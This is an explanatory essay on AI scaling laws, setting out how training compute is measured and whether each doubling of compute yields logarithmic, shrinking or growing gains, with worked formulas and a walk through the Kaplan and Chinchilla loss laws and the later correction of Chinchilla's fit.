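# Whether AI scaling laws are worse than logarithmic, and what a doubling of compute yields

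## The dispute over what more computing power buys

AI scaling laws are formulas that relate a model's performance to its size and to the computing power and data used to train it. Researchers derive them by training models of increasing size, measuring how well each performs and fitting a curve to the results. The curves have stayed smooth as models have grown many times larger, and the leading AI companies use them to plan their spending. Most people agree that more computing power makes a better model, but they disagree about how much better, and about whether the next doubling will bring as much improvement as the last.

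### Counting the computation

A language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, a computer feeds the network text, compares its predictions with the text that actually comes next, adjusts the parameters slightly and repeats. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes. Its unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is roughly one addition or multiplication of two decimal numbers.

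Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that keeps large public databases on AI models and hardware, describes two ways to estimate training compute in *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*. One uses the model's design and the amount of training data, and the other uses the hardware and how long it ran. For example, a model might have 100 billion parameters and learn from 10 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The usual rule of thumb is six operations per parameter per token, which gives 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁴ operations (FLOP). The hardware method would give the same figure, without any details of the model, if 10,000 chips had run for a little over 17 days at 400 trillion useful operations per second each. *Training compute thresholds*, a collection of studies for the EU's AI Act, covers the same two methods because training compute can serve as a rough proxy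 for a model's capabilities.

The count covers only the computing used to train the final version of a model. It leaves out earlier experiments and abandoned runs, and the computing used later when people use the model.

Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), an essay by the philosopher Toby Ord, gives about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-2, 3 × 10²³ for GPT-3 and 2 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4, an increase of around 70 times at each step. According to Epoch AI, the largest training run with a known figure as of September 2026 was Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is about 125,000 times as much as GPT-2, or about 17 doublings.

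### Loss and benchmarks

Researchers measure the results of this computation in two main ways, and much of the dispute arises because people have different measures in mind.

The first is loss, a model's average error in predicting the next token. The model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and its loss on that token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next token. A model that gave the right token one chance in eight has a loss of about 2.08, one that gave it one chance in four has a loss of about 1.39, and one that was certain and correct has a loss of zero. These losses are averaged over a large body of text, and lower is better. Loss is convenient because training works directly to reduce it and because it changes smoothly. Its drawback is that users care about what a model can do, and they can't tell from a drop from 2.0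 to 1.9 whether it can now fix a bug that it could not fix before.

Benchmarks are closer to what users care about. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, such as exam questions, mathematics problems or programming exercises, usually scored by the percentage the model gets right. Scores cannot exceed 100%, and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) points out that most benchmarks saturate within years or even months of their introduction. Any one test therefore records only a short stretch of progress. Developers can also tune a model to do well on popular tests without improving it equally at other tasks.

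### Why the axis multiplies

Charts of AI performance nearly always put compute on a logarithmic axis, where each step to the right multiplies the amount by a constant factor instead of adding a constant amount. The practical reason is to spread out models that an ordinary axis would crowd together. On a metre-wide chart with an ordinary axis ending at Grok 4, GPT-4 would sit 4 centimetres from the left edge, GPT-3 about half a millimetre from it, and GPT-2 too close to it to see.

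It also changes how the returns look. The numbers below are invented.

| Compute (units) | Score | Gain from the doubling | Gain per unit of compute added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | – | – |
| 2 | 45 | 5 | 5.00 |
| 4 | 50 | 5 | 2.50 |
| 8 | 55 | 5 | 1.25 |
| 16 | 60 | 5 | 0.63 |
| 32 | 65 | 5 | 0.31 |

On a logarithmic axis, these six points lie evenly spaced along a straight line, which looks like steady progress. On an ordinary axis, the first five crowd into the left half of the chart and the right half shows only the climb from 60 to 65. The curve looks nearly flat by the end because the last five-point gain took sixteen times as much compute as the first. Both charts are accurate, but Ord complains that the straight lines in the charts AI companies publish really show severe diminishing returns.

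### Three positions

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, gave the best-known statement of the logarithmic position in his February 2025 essay *Three Observations*. He wrote that a model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources" that go into training and running it. The main resources he lists are training compute, data and inference compute (the computation a finished model does when it answers), and he expects predictable gains to continue as long as the spending does. If he is right, every doubling of resources adds the same amount of intelligence, which is the pattern in the table. He does not say what unit he measures intelligence in.

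Others have tried to supply one. *Intelligence scales as the logarithm of compute and data*, a post on the forum LessWrong, offers a rough exchange rate of 50 IQ points for every tenfold increase in compute, with a plausible range of 25 to 100. That comes to about 15 points per doubling. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* arrives at around one human standard deviation per tenfold increase, partly by comparing two OpenAI models on exams that people also sit. One standard deviation is 15 points on the usual IQ scale, so the two estimates agree on the shape of the curve and differ by a factor of about three on its slope. (Both count improved methods as extra compute.)

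The second position is that returns are worse than logarithmic: each doubling adds less than the one before, and the gains shrink toward zero. An early illustration comes from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, and concerns computer programs written by AI. Raising the computing budget from $10 million to $100 million lifted the share of programs that passed their tests from about 65% to about 75%. CSET's projection for a billion-dollar model was only about 80%, and for a trillion-dollar model 90%. The first tenfold increase thus bought ten points, the second five, and the next three a little over three points each. (Record pass rates had already overtaken these numbers when CSET published them, because people had found cleverer ways to use existing models.)

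Returns can also be worse than logarithmic in theory. Suppose a system generates many candidate answers and keeps the best. *Better than logarithmic returns to reasoning*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calculates that if the candidates' quality follows a bell curve, the quality of the best one grows roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of candidates. Twice the improvement then takes four times as many doublings of that number.

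People who take the third position often accept all of this about loss and test scores but reply that these are the wrong things to measure. They hold that returns on the measures that matter are linear or better, so doubling compute at least doubles the result. *Log-linear Scaling is Worth the Cost due to Gains in Long-Horizon Tasks* accepts that accuracy on single questions rises only with the logarithm of compute and data. It argues that the economic benefit comes mainly from long tasks, and that we should therefore track the chance that a model successfully completes a task of many steps. Altman also belongs in this group, because he claims that the economic value of intelligence rises far faster than intelligence does. This is consistent with his other position, since a logarithmic curve for one measure does not determine the curve for another.

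### How fast compute and methods are growing

According to the November 2026 update of Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the compute used to train frontier language models, the most capable of their time, has grown about fivefold a year since 2020 (90% interval: fourfold to sixfold), doubling every 5.2 months. Most of the growth comes from higher spending. Training costs grow by a factor of about 3.5 a year, while the performance of AI chips per dollar has grown by a factor of about 1.5 a year since 2023. Multiplying the two gives roughly the fivefold total.

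Training compute may have grown more slowly in recent years than the long-term trend suggests. Grok 4, released in July 2025, was still the largest known training run more than a year later. Companies often don't disclose their compute figures, so larger runs may well exist. But Anson Ho also remarked in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026) that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute.

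Chip supply is a further constraint. The combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows about 2.5 times a year, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. The top companies have been growing faster than that. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* for November 2026 puts the growth of compute spending at four times a year for Anthropic and three for OpenAI. They can outpace chip supply as long as others hold much of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* suggests that the top companies could hold a much larger share within a few years. Their growth would then depend more directly on how fast the industry makes chips.

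Greater efficiency can also get more out of a training run, without adding chips. Lu (2026), in *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings*, argues that the compute in a scaling law is best understood as an abstract amount of calculation, and that the resources needed to perform it depend on how efficient the hardware and software are. On this view, diminishing returns make scaling increasingly burdensome in practice, and it can continue only if efficiency also keeps doubling.

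Forecasters account for better methods by using effective compute, which is the actual compute multiplied by all the gains in efficiency since some starting date. If a new algorithm or cleaner training data lets a developer reach the same performance with a third of the compute, that counts as a threefold gain, and a run of 10²⁶ FLOP is treated as 3 × 10²⁶.

The rate of these gains is poorly known. An older study, Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models*, found that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, which is a gain of a little under threefold a year. Ho's best guess in 2026 is much higher, about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold, and he says his answer could easily change. The central estimates he collects for the main phase of training range from 3 to 20 times a year, and their error bars run from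 1.1 to 300. The data are thin because few models have both a known compute figure and scores on a test that lasted long enough to be useful. The statistical models also rely on doubtful assumptions. One of Ho's papers assumed that every company had equally good methods at any given moment, and a critic calculated that this alone could have made the estimated growth rate as much as nine times too high.

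The gain from a method can depend on the size of the training run. Ho describes experiments comparing a modern transformer, the network design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM design. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. Some of the progress that seems to come from new ideas may therefore come from a few old ones that help more as runs get bigger. If so, no single multiplier converts actual compute into effective compute at every scale.

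Taken at face value, fivefold growth in compute and tenfold growth in efficiency make effective compute grow fiftyfold a year, which is between five and six doublings. Ho's interval for efficiency alone widens that to between 10 and 250 times a year, or about three to eight doublings. This changes the estimated yield of a doubling, because a year of observed progress leaves less than half as much for each doubling when divided among eight as when divided among three.

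Forecasters care about the shape of the curve because compute has been growing exponentially. If returns are logarithmic, exponential growth in compute produces steady progress, which slows only if the growth in compute slows. If returns are worse than logarithmic, progress slows even while spending keeps multiplying. If returns are linear or better, progress accelerates until money, chips or power run short.

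## The curve that each kind of gain per doubling requires

If we know how the gain from each doubling of compute compares with the gain from the previous doubling at every scale, we can derive the performance curve with some short algebra. In the formulas below, C is training compute and f(C) is a model's performance on a measure where higher is better.

### Gains of a fixed size

On Altman's view, every doubling adds the same amount. If that amount is k, then

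f(2C) = f(C) + k.

Starting from some amount of compute C₀, one doubling adds k, two add 2k and n add nk. Getting from C₀ to C takes log₂(C/C₀) doublings, so

f(C) = f(C₀) + k log₂(C/C₀).

This is a logarithm. The invented score in the earlier table, which started at 40 and rose by 5 with every doubling, follows 40 + 5 log₂ C. Changing the base of the logarithm only changes the units, so 5 points per doubling is the same as 16.6 points per tenfold increase.

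The doubling rule fixes the curve only at C₀, 2C₀, 4C₀ and so on. Between those points the curve could ripple smoothly up and down in a pattern that repeats with every doubling. *Discrete scale invariance and complex dimensions* (Sornette, 1998) reviews many systems that behave like this. A simple case is the Cantor set, made by cutting the middle third out of a line, then out of each remaining piece, and so on forever. Magnifying it by three always reveals twice as many pieces, but magnifying it by 1.5 doesn't multiply the count by a fixed factor, so the count wobbles around its trend. To rule out ripples, the rule has to hold for other factors as well. Tripling is enough if it also adds a fixed amount and the curve has no jumps, because no ripple can repeat both with every doubling and with every tripling. The formulas below are for curves without ripples.

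### Gains of a fixed percentage

Suppose instead that every doubling raises performance by the same percentage, g:

f(2C) = (1 + g) f(C).

Then n doublings multiply performance by (1 + g)ⁿ, and the curve is a power law:

f(C) = f(C₀) × (C/C₀)^p, where p = log₂(1 + g).

A gain of 10% per doubling gives an exponent of about 0.14. A gain of 41% gives 0.5, which is a square root. Returns are linear only if the gain is exactly 100%, and super-linear only if it is higher.

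A fixed percentage gain per doubling of compute, however small, eventually outgrows a logarithm, because it applies to an ever larger base. In an extreme example from the Forethought essay, Ord takes the scaling laws that OpenAI published in 2020 and defines accuracy as the reciprocal of loss, so halving the loss doubles the accuracy. Accuracy then grows as the 1/20th power of compute. Each doubling of compute improves accuracy by only 3.5%, so accuracy takes 20 doublings, or about a million times as much compute, to double. But the next 20 doublings would add twice as much accuracy as the first 20 did.

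Percentage gains also depend on where the scale has its zero. A rise from 40 to 45 on a test is a gain of 12.5%. If the test is multiple choice with four options, guessing alone earns 25 points. Measured from that baseline, the same improvement is a rise from 15 to 20, or 33%, and the implied exponent is 0.42 instead of 0.17. Fixed added gains don't have this problem, because moving the zero doesn't change the difference between two scores.

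The zero matters for loss too. Lu calls the scaling law for loss a ratio law because it relates a relative change in compute to a relative change in loss and doesn't guarantee any particular ability at a given budget. In the formula Lu uses, L = E + KC^(−κ), a doubling of compute removes a fixed percentage of the reducible loss, the part above the floor E, and leaves E unchanged.

### Gains that shrink

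If the first doubling of compute adds 5 points and each later doubling adds 90% as much as the one before, the gains are 5, 4.5, 4.05 and so on, and their total always stays below 5/(1 − 0.9) = 50. A score that starts at 40 can therefore approach 90 but can't reach it. Whenever gains shrink by a constant factor, the curve has a ceiling, and each doubling closes the same fraction of the remaining distance to it.

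In any scaling law with an irreducible loss, each doubling of compute improves loss by less than the one before. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) uses a formula in which the reducible loss varies as C^(−0.155), so each doubling brings about 90% of the previous one's improvement. The paper compares a developer whose spending on compute grows about 3.6-fold a year with one who never spends more than $1,000, assuming both benefit equally from better chips and algorithms. With the paper's numbers, the richer developer's lead in loss grows until a little over three years after the two had equal budgets. It then shrinks, because the richer developer has little reducible loss left to remove and the poorer one still has plenty. Under logarithmic returns, the lead would keep growing by the same amount every year.

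In *The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns*, Shukla (2025) explicitly claims that returns to compute are worse than logarithmic on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. In his fitted curve, the gain shrinks by a factor of about 3.6 with each successive tenfold increase in compute, so each doubling brings about 68% of the gain of the one before. He estimates a gain of about 12 points per tenfold increase at 10²⁵ FLOP, 3 points at 10²⁶ and less than 1 point beyond 10²⁷.

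This is weak evidence about AI progress in general. Scores on the test can't exceed 100%, so gains near the top have to shrink regardless of how the models' underlying ability changes. Shukla also anchored the curve to only two models and took its exponent, 0.34, from DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study of loss, where it describes model size; the exponent for compute is less than half as large. His numbers are also inconsistent. He puts the ceiling near 95%, but a curve that is at 90% at 10²⁵ FLOP, rises at 12 points per tenfold increase in compute and flattens at the stated pace would gain a little over nine more points, reaching a ceiling near 99%.

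Shrinking gains don't always lead to a ceiling. Suppose the first doubling adds 5 points, the second 5/2, the third 5/3 and the nth 5/n. These gains shrink toward zero, but their sum grows without limit, roughly as the logarithm of the number of doublings. The number of doublings is itself a logarithm of compute, so f grows like log log C, which is worse than logarithmic but unbounded. At this rate, seventeen doublings, roughly the increase in compute from GPT-2 to Grok 4, would add about 17 points, and the next seventeen would add less than 4. A logarithm with the same first gain would add 85 points over each seventeen doublings.

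CSET's projection for AI-written programs is closer to the 1/n pattern than to a constant ratio. In that projection, the first two tenfold increases in budget raise the pass rate by ten points and then five, and a trillion-dollar model passes 90% of the time. The 1/n pattern would give that model a pass rate of about 88%. If each later gain were instead half the one before, the rate would be about 84%. A pass rate can't follow the 1/n pattern forever, because it can't exceed 100%.

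How fast the gains shrink determines whether performance has a ceiling. If the gain from the nth doubling shrinks like 1/n², the gains never add up to more than about 1.64 times the first one. If it shrinks only like 1/√n, performance grows with the square root of the logarithm of compute, the pattern mentioned earlier for a system that generates many candidate answers and keeps the best. Gains can also level off above zero. A series such as 5, 4.5, 4.25, 4.125 settles at 4 points per doubling, which is ordinary logarithmic growth in the long run. So a few falling gains in a row are not enough to show that returns are worse than logarithmic.

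### One formula for most of these curves

Most of these forms belong to a single family with one adjustable number, λ (lambda):

f(C) = (C^λ − 1)/λ.

Statisticians use the same formula, called the Box–Cox transformation, to reshape skewed data. With λ = 1 it gives C − 1, a straight line. With λ = −1 it gives 1 − 1/C, which never reaches 1. With λ = 0 it gives zero divided by zero, but its value approaches the natural logarithm of C as λ approaches zero. The textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) shows this with L'Hôpital's rule, which replaces the top and bottom of such a fraction with their rates of change. Here the rates with respect to λ are C^λ ln C and 1, so their quotient at λ = 0 is ln C. For C = 1,000, the formula gives 9.95 at λ = 0.1, 7.15 at λ = 0.01 and 6.93 at λ = 0.001, and ln 1,000 is 6.91.

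The gain from one doubling is

f(2C) − f(C) = C^λ × (2^λ − 1)/λ.

The next doubling starts from 2C instead of C, so the ratio of its gain to the previous one is 2^λ at every scale. This ratio is above 1 for positive λ, exactly 1 for the logarithm and below 1 for curves with a ceiling. Moving the zero of the performance scale or changing its units doesn't change the ratio, so ratios are safer to compare than percentage gains.

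Every curve in the table below gains 5 points from its first doubling. The log log curve is the only one outside the family, because its ratio changes with each doubling. It climbs more slowly than the logarithm but eventually passes every curve with a ceiling.

| Ratio of successive gains | λ | Curve | Total gain after 10 doublings | Total gain after 20 doublings | Compute needed for a total gain of 100 |
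|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | Linear | 5,115 | 5.2 million | 21 times |
| 1.41 | 0.5 | Square root | 374 | 12,349 | 86 times |
| 1.1 | 0.14 | Power law | 80 | 286 | About 3,000 times |
| 1 | 0 | Logarithm | 50 | 100 | About 1 million times |
| 1/2, 2/3, 3/4, … | – | Log log | 14.6 | 18.0 | About 270 million doublings |
| 0.9 | −0.15 | Ceiling at 50 | 32.6 | 43.9 | No amount is enough |
| 0.5 | −1 | Ceiling at 10 | Just under 10 | Just under 10 | No amount is enough |

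The last column shows how the compute required to reach a target grows on each curve. For positive λ the growth is polynomial, and in the long run the required compute rises with the 1/λ power of the target. On the square-root curve, for example, a target twice as far away takes about four times the compute. For the logarithm the growth is exponential, since every further 5 points doubles the required compute. For log log it is an exponential of an exponential.

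When gains have a ceiling, the compute needed to reach a target rises steeply as the target nears that ceiling. Lu gives the compute needed to reach a target loss as proportional to (L_target − E)^(−1/κ), which grows without limit as the target nears the floor, E. On the curve with a ratio of 0.9, a total gain of 40 points takes about 40,000 times the starting compute, and a gain of 49 takes about 150 billion times. On the logarithmic curve, the same gains take 256 times and about 900 times the starting compute.

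Computer scientists often call a problem tractable if the compute it needs grows polynomially, and intractable if it grows exponentially. Ord argues in the Forethought essay that AI scaling looks bad in either case. Logarithmic returns require exponentially more compute, which is typical of brute force. OpenAI's power law requires polynomially more, but with a 20th power, and exponents in practice are rarely above 3. He adds that the Chinchilla results are worse than polynomial, because on a log-log plot their curve bends away from the straight line of a power law. The irreducible loss, E, explains the bend. If loss can't fall below E, then accuracy, measured as the reciprocal of loss, can't rise above 1/E with any amount of compute.

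It can be hard to tell from a limited range of data whether a curve has a ceiling. The LessWrong post *A quick note on AI scaling asymptotes* points out that the OpenAI and Chinchilla laws behave alike over a certain range but very differently in the limit. The post's version of the OpenAI formula and the Chinchilla-type formula that Gundlach and colleagues use give losses within 4% of each other from 10¹⁸ to 10²¹ FLOP. At 10³⁰ FLOP, the OpenAI formula gives 0.83, while the Chinchilla-type formula gives 1.72, just above its floor of 1.7.

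The same family of curves is used to model how much good money does. An Effective Altruism Forum post, *Pareto-Distributed Opportunities Imply Isoelastic Utility*, reports that the funder Open Philanthropy modelled the returns to spending at the charity evaluator GiveWell with a curve equivalent to λ = 0.625. On that curve, each doubling of spending does about one and a half times as much good as the doubling before. Open Philanthropy assumed logarithmic returns by default for its own grants. In a post for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Owen Cotton-Barratt proposed a "law of logarithmic returns" for fields, such as scientific research, that contain many unrelated problems, but only over "a reasonable range" of resources. Logarithmic returns are thus fairly ordinary rather than a weakness peculiar to neural networks, though that is no evidence that AI follows a logarithm.

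### Gain per doubling and gain per FLOP

Diminishing returns ordinarily means that each extra unit of input adds less than the last. In the λ family, the gain from one more FLOP is proportional to C^(λ−1), which falls as C grows whenever λ is below 1, so every curve below linear has diminishing returns in this sense. The gain per doubling falls only when λ is below zero.

When performance is compute raised to a power between zero and one, the gain per FLOP falls while the gain per doubling rises. Suppose performance is the square root of compute. Going from 100 units to 200 adds 4.1 points, or 0.041 per unit. Going from 10,000 units to 20,000 adds 41 points, or 0.0041 per unit. Two people can therefore disagree about whether returns are shrinking or growing and both be right, because one is measuring the gain per unit and the other the gain per doubling.

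Much of the argument about scaling is over whether the gains justify the resources, rather than over the shape of the curve. Ord's complaint is mainly about how little each unit of resources adds. In a LessWrong reply, *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series*, a reader accepts that the scaling laws "seem to be logarithmic" but still expects "continued immense growth in capabilities". The reader assumes that algorithms improve about threefold a year and hardware 1.4-fold, so that effective compute grows tenfold every 1.6 years even if AI's share of the economy stops rising. On a logarithmic curve, each tenfold increase adds as much as the last, although each FLOP in it adds only a tenth as much. Ord and the reader could therefore accept the same curve and differ only over whether the gains are worth the resources. If one of them thought the next tenfold increase would add half as much as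 the last, they would have a disagreement about λ that data could settle.

Some people also use "diminishing returns" to mean that models are falling short of the forecast. *Scaling 'Diminishing Returns'*, a note on the writer Gwern's website, says the phrase really means results worse than an extrapolation of the known power laws. In a November 2024 comment under Econlib's *The importance of diminishing returns*, he wrote that severe diminishing returns were already well known and that researchers had measured them extensively. By his definition, a model that lands exactly on the predicted curve shows no diminishing returns, even if the curve is nearly flat. A report that scaling has "hit diminishing returns" could therefore mean either that the scaling law has failed or that it still holds.

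### Whether a gain from every doubling makes returns linear

A reliable gain from each doubling of compute can look like a linear relationship, so one might object that returns can't be logarithmic, let alone worse.

The curve depends on what "a given gain" per doubling of compute means. If it is a fixed number of points, the curve is a logarithm, so the objector is right that returns are no worse than logarithmic but wrong that they are linear. If it is a fixed percentage, the curve is a power law, which is better than logarithmic but worse than linear if the percentage is below 100. Returns are linear at exactly 100%, when performance doubles with each doubling of compute. If it means only that every doubling improves performance, the claim fits all of these curves, as well as a log log curve and a curve with a ceiling.

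The mistake is easy to make on a chart with a logarithmic compute axis, where the straight line makes the gain look proportional to compute. The total gain is proportional to the number of doublings, but each doubling requires adding as much compute as the total before it.

One doubling isn't enough to distinguish between these curves, because any of them can fit two points. Two doublings give two gains to compare, but small errors make the comparison nearly useless. Suppose a model scores 40, then 45, then 50, and each score could be off by one point. The true scores might be 39, 46 and 49, with gains of 7 and 3, or 41, 44 and 51, with gains of 3 and 7. The ratio of successive gains could then be anywhere from 0.43 to 2.33, which puts λ anywhere from −1.2 (a low ceiling) to 1.2 (better than linear).

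A longer span allows λ to be estimated much more precisely. If the score were unbounded and rose by 50 points over ten doublings and by 50 more over the next ten, the same errors would keep λ within about 0.01 of zero. Few benchmarks last for twenty doublings.

### Changing the measure changes the curve

So far each curve has described a single measure of performance. Suppose now that one measure, S, grows with the logarithm of compute, and that something else, V, grows exponentially with S:

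S = a ln C and V = e^(kS).

Substituting the first formula into the second gives

V = e^(ka ln C) = C^(ak).

V grows as a power of compute, and the exponent depends on how fast S rises with compute and how fast V rises with S. If S gains 5 points per doubling of compute and V doubles every 5 points, V is linear in compute. If V takes 10 points to double, it grows with the square root of compute, and if it takes 2.5, it grows with the square of compute. Altman's claims about intelligence and its economic value are compatible for this reason.

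*Intelligence scales as the logarithm of compute and data* gives a figure of about 15 IQ points per doubling of compute. At that rate, anything that doubles in value with every 15 points would be linear in compute. The post concedes that, in theory, any two measures of intelligence are equally valid if one always rises when the other does, but argues that the logarithmic scale is the most natural one to use.

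Psychologists had a similar argument about sensation. Under Fechner's law, the strength of a sensation grows with the logarithm of the stimulus, while under Stevens's law it grows as a power of the stimulus. *About solving the Fechner-Stevens problem* (2021) argues that the two laws give equivalent measurements, because the logarithm turns ratios on Stevens's scale into differences on Fechner's. Its example is a row of circles, each with twice the area of the one before. Each circle is double the last on Stevens's scale and one unit more on Fechner's.

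Loss can be described in the same two ways, and in a third. Under OpenAI's 2020 law, as Ord's essay presents it, loss falls from 6 to 3 over 20 doublings of compute. The table below assumes that the law holds for another 40 doublings, far beyond anything OpenAI tested.

| Doublings of compute | Loss | Total reduction in loss | Times the loss has halved | Accuracy (1/loss) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0.17 |
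| 20 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0.33 |
| 40 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 2 | 0.67 |
| 60 | 0.75 | 5.25 | 3 | 1.33 |

All three columns describe the same models making the same predictions. Returns are worse than logarithmic when measured by the reduction in loss, because each block of 20 doublings reduces loss half as much as the one before, and the total reduction can never exceed 6. The number of times loss has halved rises by one with each block, which is exactly logarithmic. Accuracy grows as a power law, and its gains double from each block to the next.

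Changing the measure doesn't change how much compute a particular result takes. If writing a certain kind of working program requires a loss of 3, it takes 20 doublings from the starting point on any measure. Changing the measure also rarely removes a ceiling. If S levels off at 100, then e^(kS) levels off at e^(100k), however large k is. An exponential payoff turns a logarithm into a power law and can turn log log growth into a logarithm, but it can't make a bounded measure unbounded. With an irreducible loss of 1.7, all three measures in the table would flatten out, and accuracy would never pass 0.59. Only a measure that goes to infinity as the loss nears its floor, such as the reciprocal of the reducible loss, would keep growing.

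Ord allows that money might be such a different measure. Financial returns could rise so fast with technical quality that they grow more than linearly with compute, which he notes would explain why a few companies each invest as much as they can. Accuracy in his example grows with the 1/20th power of compute, so by the composition rule revenue would have to grow with the 20th power of accuracy even to grow linearly with compute. Revenue would then have to double with each 3.5% improvement in accuracy.

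## How training compute lowers prediction error

Training adjusts a model's parameters to reduce its loss, so any effect of extra training compute on the model's abilities starts with lower loss. Researchers have tested scaling laws more thoroughly on loss than on any other measure, using hundreds of training runs and several competing formulas.

### The 2020 law

At OpenAI, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers with anywhere from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens of web text. They found that loss followed a power law in the number of parameters, in the amount of data and in compute, as long as the other ingredients weren't holding the model back. For compute, the law was

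L = (C₀/C)^0.050,

with C₀ a constant of about 2.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Each doubling of compute multiplies the loss by 2^(−0.05), a cut of 3.4%, so halving the loss takes the 20 doublings of Ord's example. Doubling only the parameters cut it by about 5%, and doubling only the data by about 6%.

The trend held over eight orders of magnitude of compute with no sign of flattening, but Kaplan and colleagues knew that it had to flatten eventually, because no model can predict text perfectly. They also found that their own laws conflicted. They recommended using most of any added compute to train bigger models and increasing the data only slowly, but their law for data implied that so little text could not produce losses as low as their compute law predicted. The two curves crossed at around 9 × 10²³ FLOP and a loss of 1.7, give or take a factor of ten in compute. They expected the laws to fail at or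 before that point, which lies between the compute budgets of GPT-3 and GPT-4, so the 2020 law was not a forecast for runs as large as today's.

### Adding a floor

Two years later, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models at DeepMind, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters and 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They fitted a formula with three parts:

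L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the irreducible loss, which even an ideal predictor would suffer because text is partly unpredictable. After the words "she was born in", for example, many continuations are reasonable, and no amount of training reveals which one a particular author chose. The second term is the cost of having only N parameters, and the third is the cost of stopping after D tokens.

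The study also changed how developers spend compute. For a tenfold larger budget, Kaplan and colleagues had recommended a model 5.5 times as large and 1.8 times as much data. Hoffmann and colleagues found that both should grow about equally, by a factor of a little over three. They attributed much of the disagreement to the learning-rate schedule, which sets how quickly the adjustments to the parameters shrink during training. Kaplan's team had used one schedule for all its runs, and Hoffmann and colleagues argued that this made short runs look less effective than they could be. According to *Skaling* (Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues, 2026), later studies instead traced the gap to how the two teams counted parameters and operations, warmed up the learning rate at the start of a run, and tuned the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the parameters. To test the new advice, DeepMind trained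 Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, on the same compute as its earlier model Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, compared with 60.0% for Gopher.

The advice was sound, but the published formula was not. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the training runs from the positions and colours of the dots in one of DeepMind's charts and fitted the formula again. The published numbers fitted these points badly. They also implied about 70 tokens per parameter, although Chinchilla itself had used 20, and one of the confidence intervals was so narrow that it would have taken some 600,000 training runs to justify. There were two causes. DeepMind had rounded the exponent β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data term by about 13% for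 a typical dataset. And the program searching for the best fit had stopped too early, because the team had averaged the errors over the runs instead of adding them up. The corrected law is

L = 1.817 + 482/N^0.348 + 2,085/D^0.366.

Under the corrected law, the best ratio is about 20 tokens per parameter, in line with Chinchilla. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) altered the original analysis in various ways and also found that its advice on balancing model size and data held up. The corrected law implies that a well-balanced model could have matched Gopher's loss with about half the compute, so fixing the balance had about the same effect as doubling compute.

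### From two ingredients to one budget

Training takes about C = 6ND operations, so a fixed budget can pay for a bigger model or for more data. Shifting compute towards parameters helps as long as it lowers the parameter term by more than it raises the data term. At the best split the two effects cancel, which happens when

αA/N^α = βB/D^β.

The two terms therefore stay in a fixed proportion and shrink at the same rate as compute grows. If N grows as C^a and D as C^(1−a), equal rates require αa = β(1−a), so a = β/(α+β). The whole reducible loss then falls as C^(−κ), where

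κ = αβ/(α+β).

The exponent for compute is about half as large as α or β because each doubling has to pay for both ingredients. Besiroglu and colleagues' numbers give κ = 0.178 and

L = 1.817 + 2,709 × C^(−0.1783).

Each doubling of compute removes 11.6% of the reducible loss. The table shows the effect at different scales. Its last three columns give the gain from the next doubling as the fall in loss, the rise in the negative natural logarithm of the reducible loss, and the rise in the reciprocal of the reducible loss.

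| Compute (FLOP) | Loss | Reducible loss | Gain: loss | Gain: −ln(reducible) | Gain: 1/reducible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁹ | 2.93 | 1.110 | 0.129 | 0.124 | 0.12 |
| 10²¹ | 2.31 | 0.488 | 0.057 | 0.124 | 0.27 |
| 10²³ | 2.03 | 0.215 | 0.025 | 0.124 | 0.61 |
| 10²⁵ | 1.91 | 0.095 | 0.011 | 0.124 | 1.39 |
| 5 × 10²⁶ | 1.86 | 0.047 | 0.0055 | 0.124 | 2.80 |

The loss in the last row is what DeepMind's 2022 methods and data would give with Grok 4's training budget, not Grok 4's own loss. It is also extrapolated far beyond DeepMind's training runs, since the largest budget in its fixed-compute experiments was 3 × 10²¹ FLOP and Chinchilla used about 6 × 10²³.

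Returns measured by loss are worse than logarithmic. A doubling of compute at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP lowers loss by about a tenth as much as a doubling at 10²¹ did, and all further doublings combined could lower it by only 0.047, less than that single doubling at 10²¹. Returns are exactly logarithmic when measured by minus the log of the reducible loss, which rises by 0.124 with every doubling. The reciprocal of the reducible loss follows a power law and grows by 13% with each doubling. That is better than logarithmic but far below linear, since the reciprocal takes 5.6 doublings of compute, a factor of about 49, to double.

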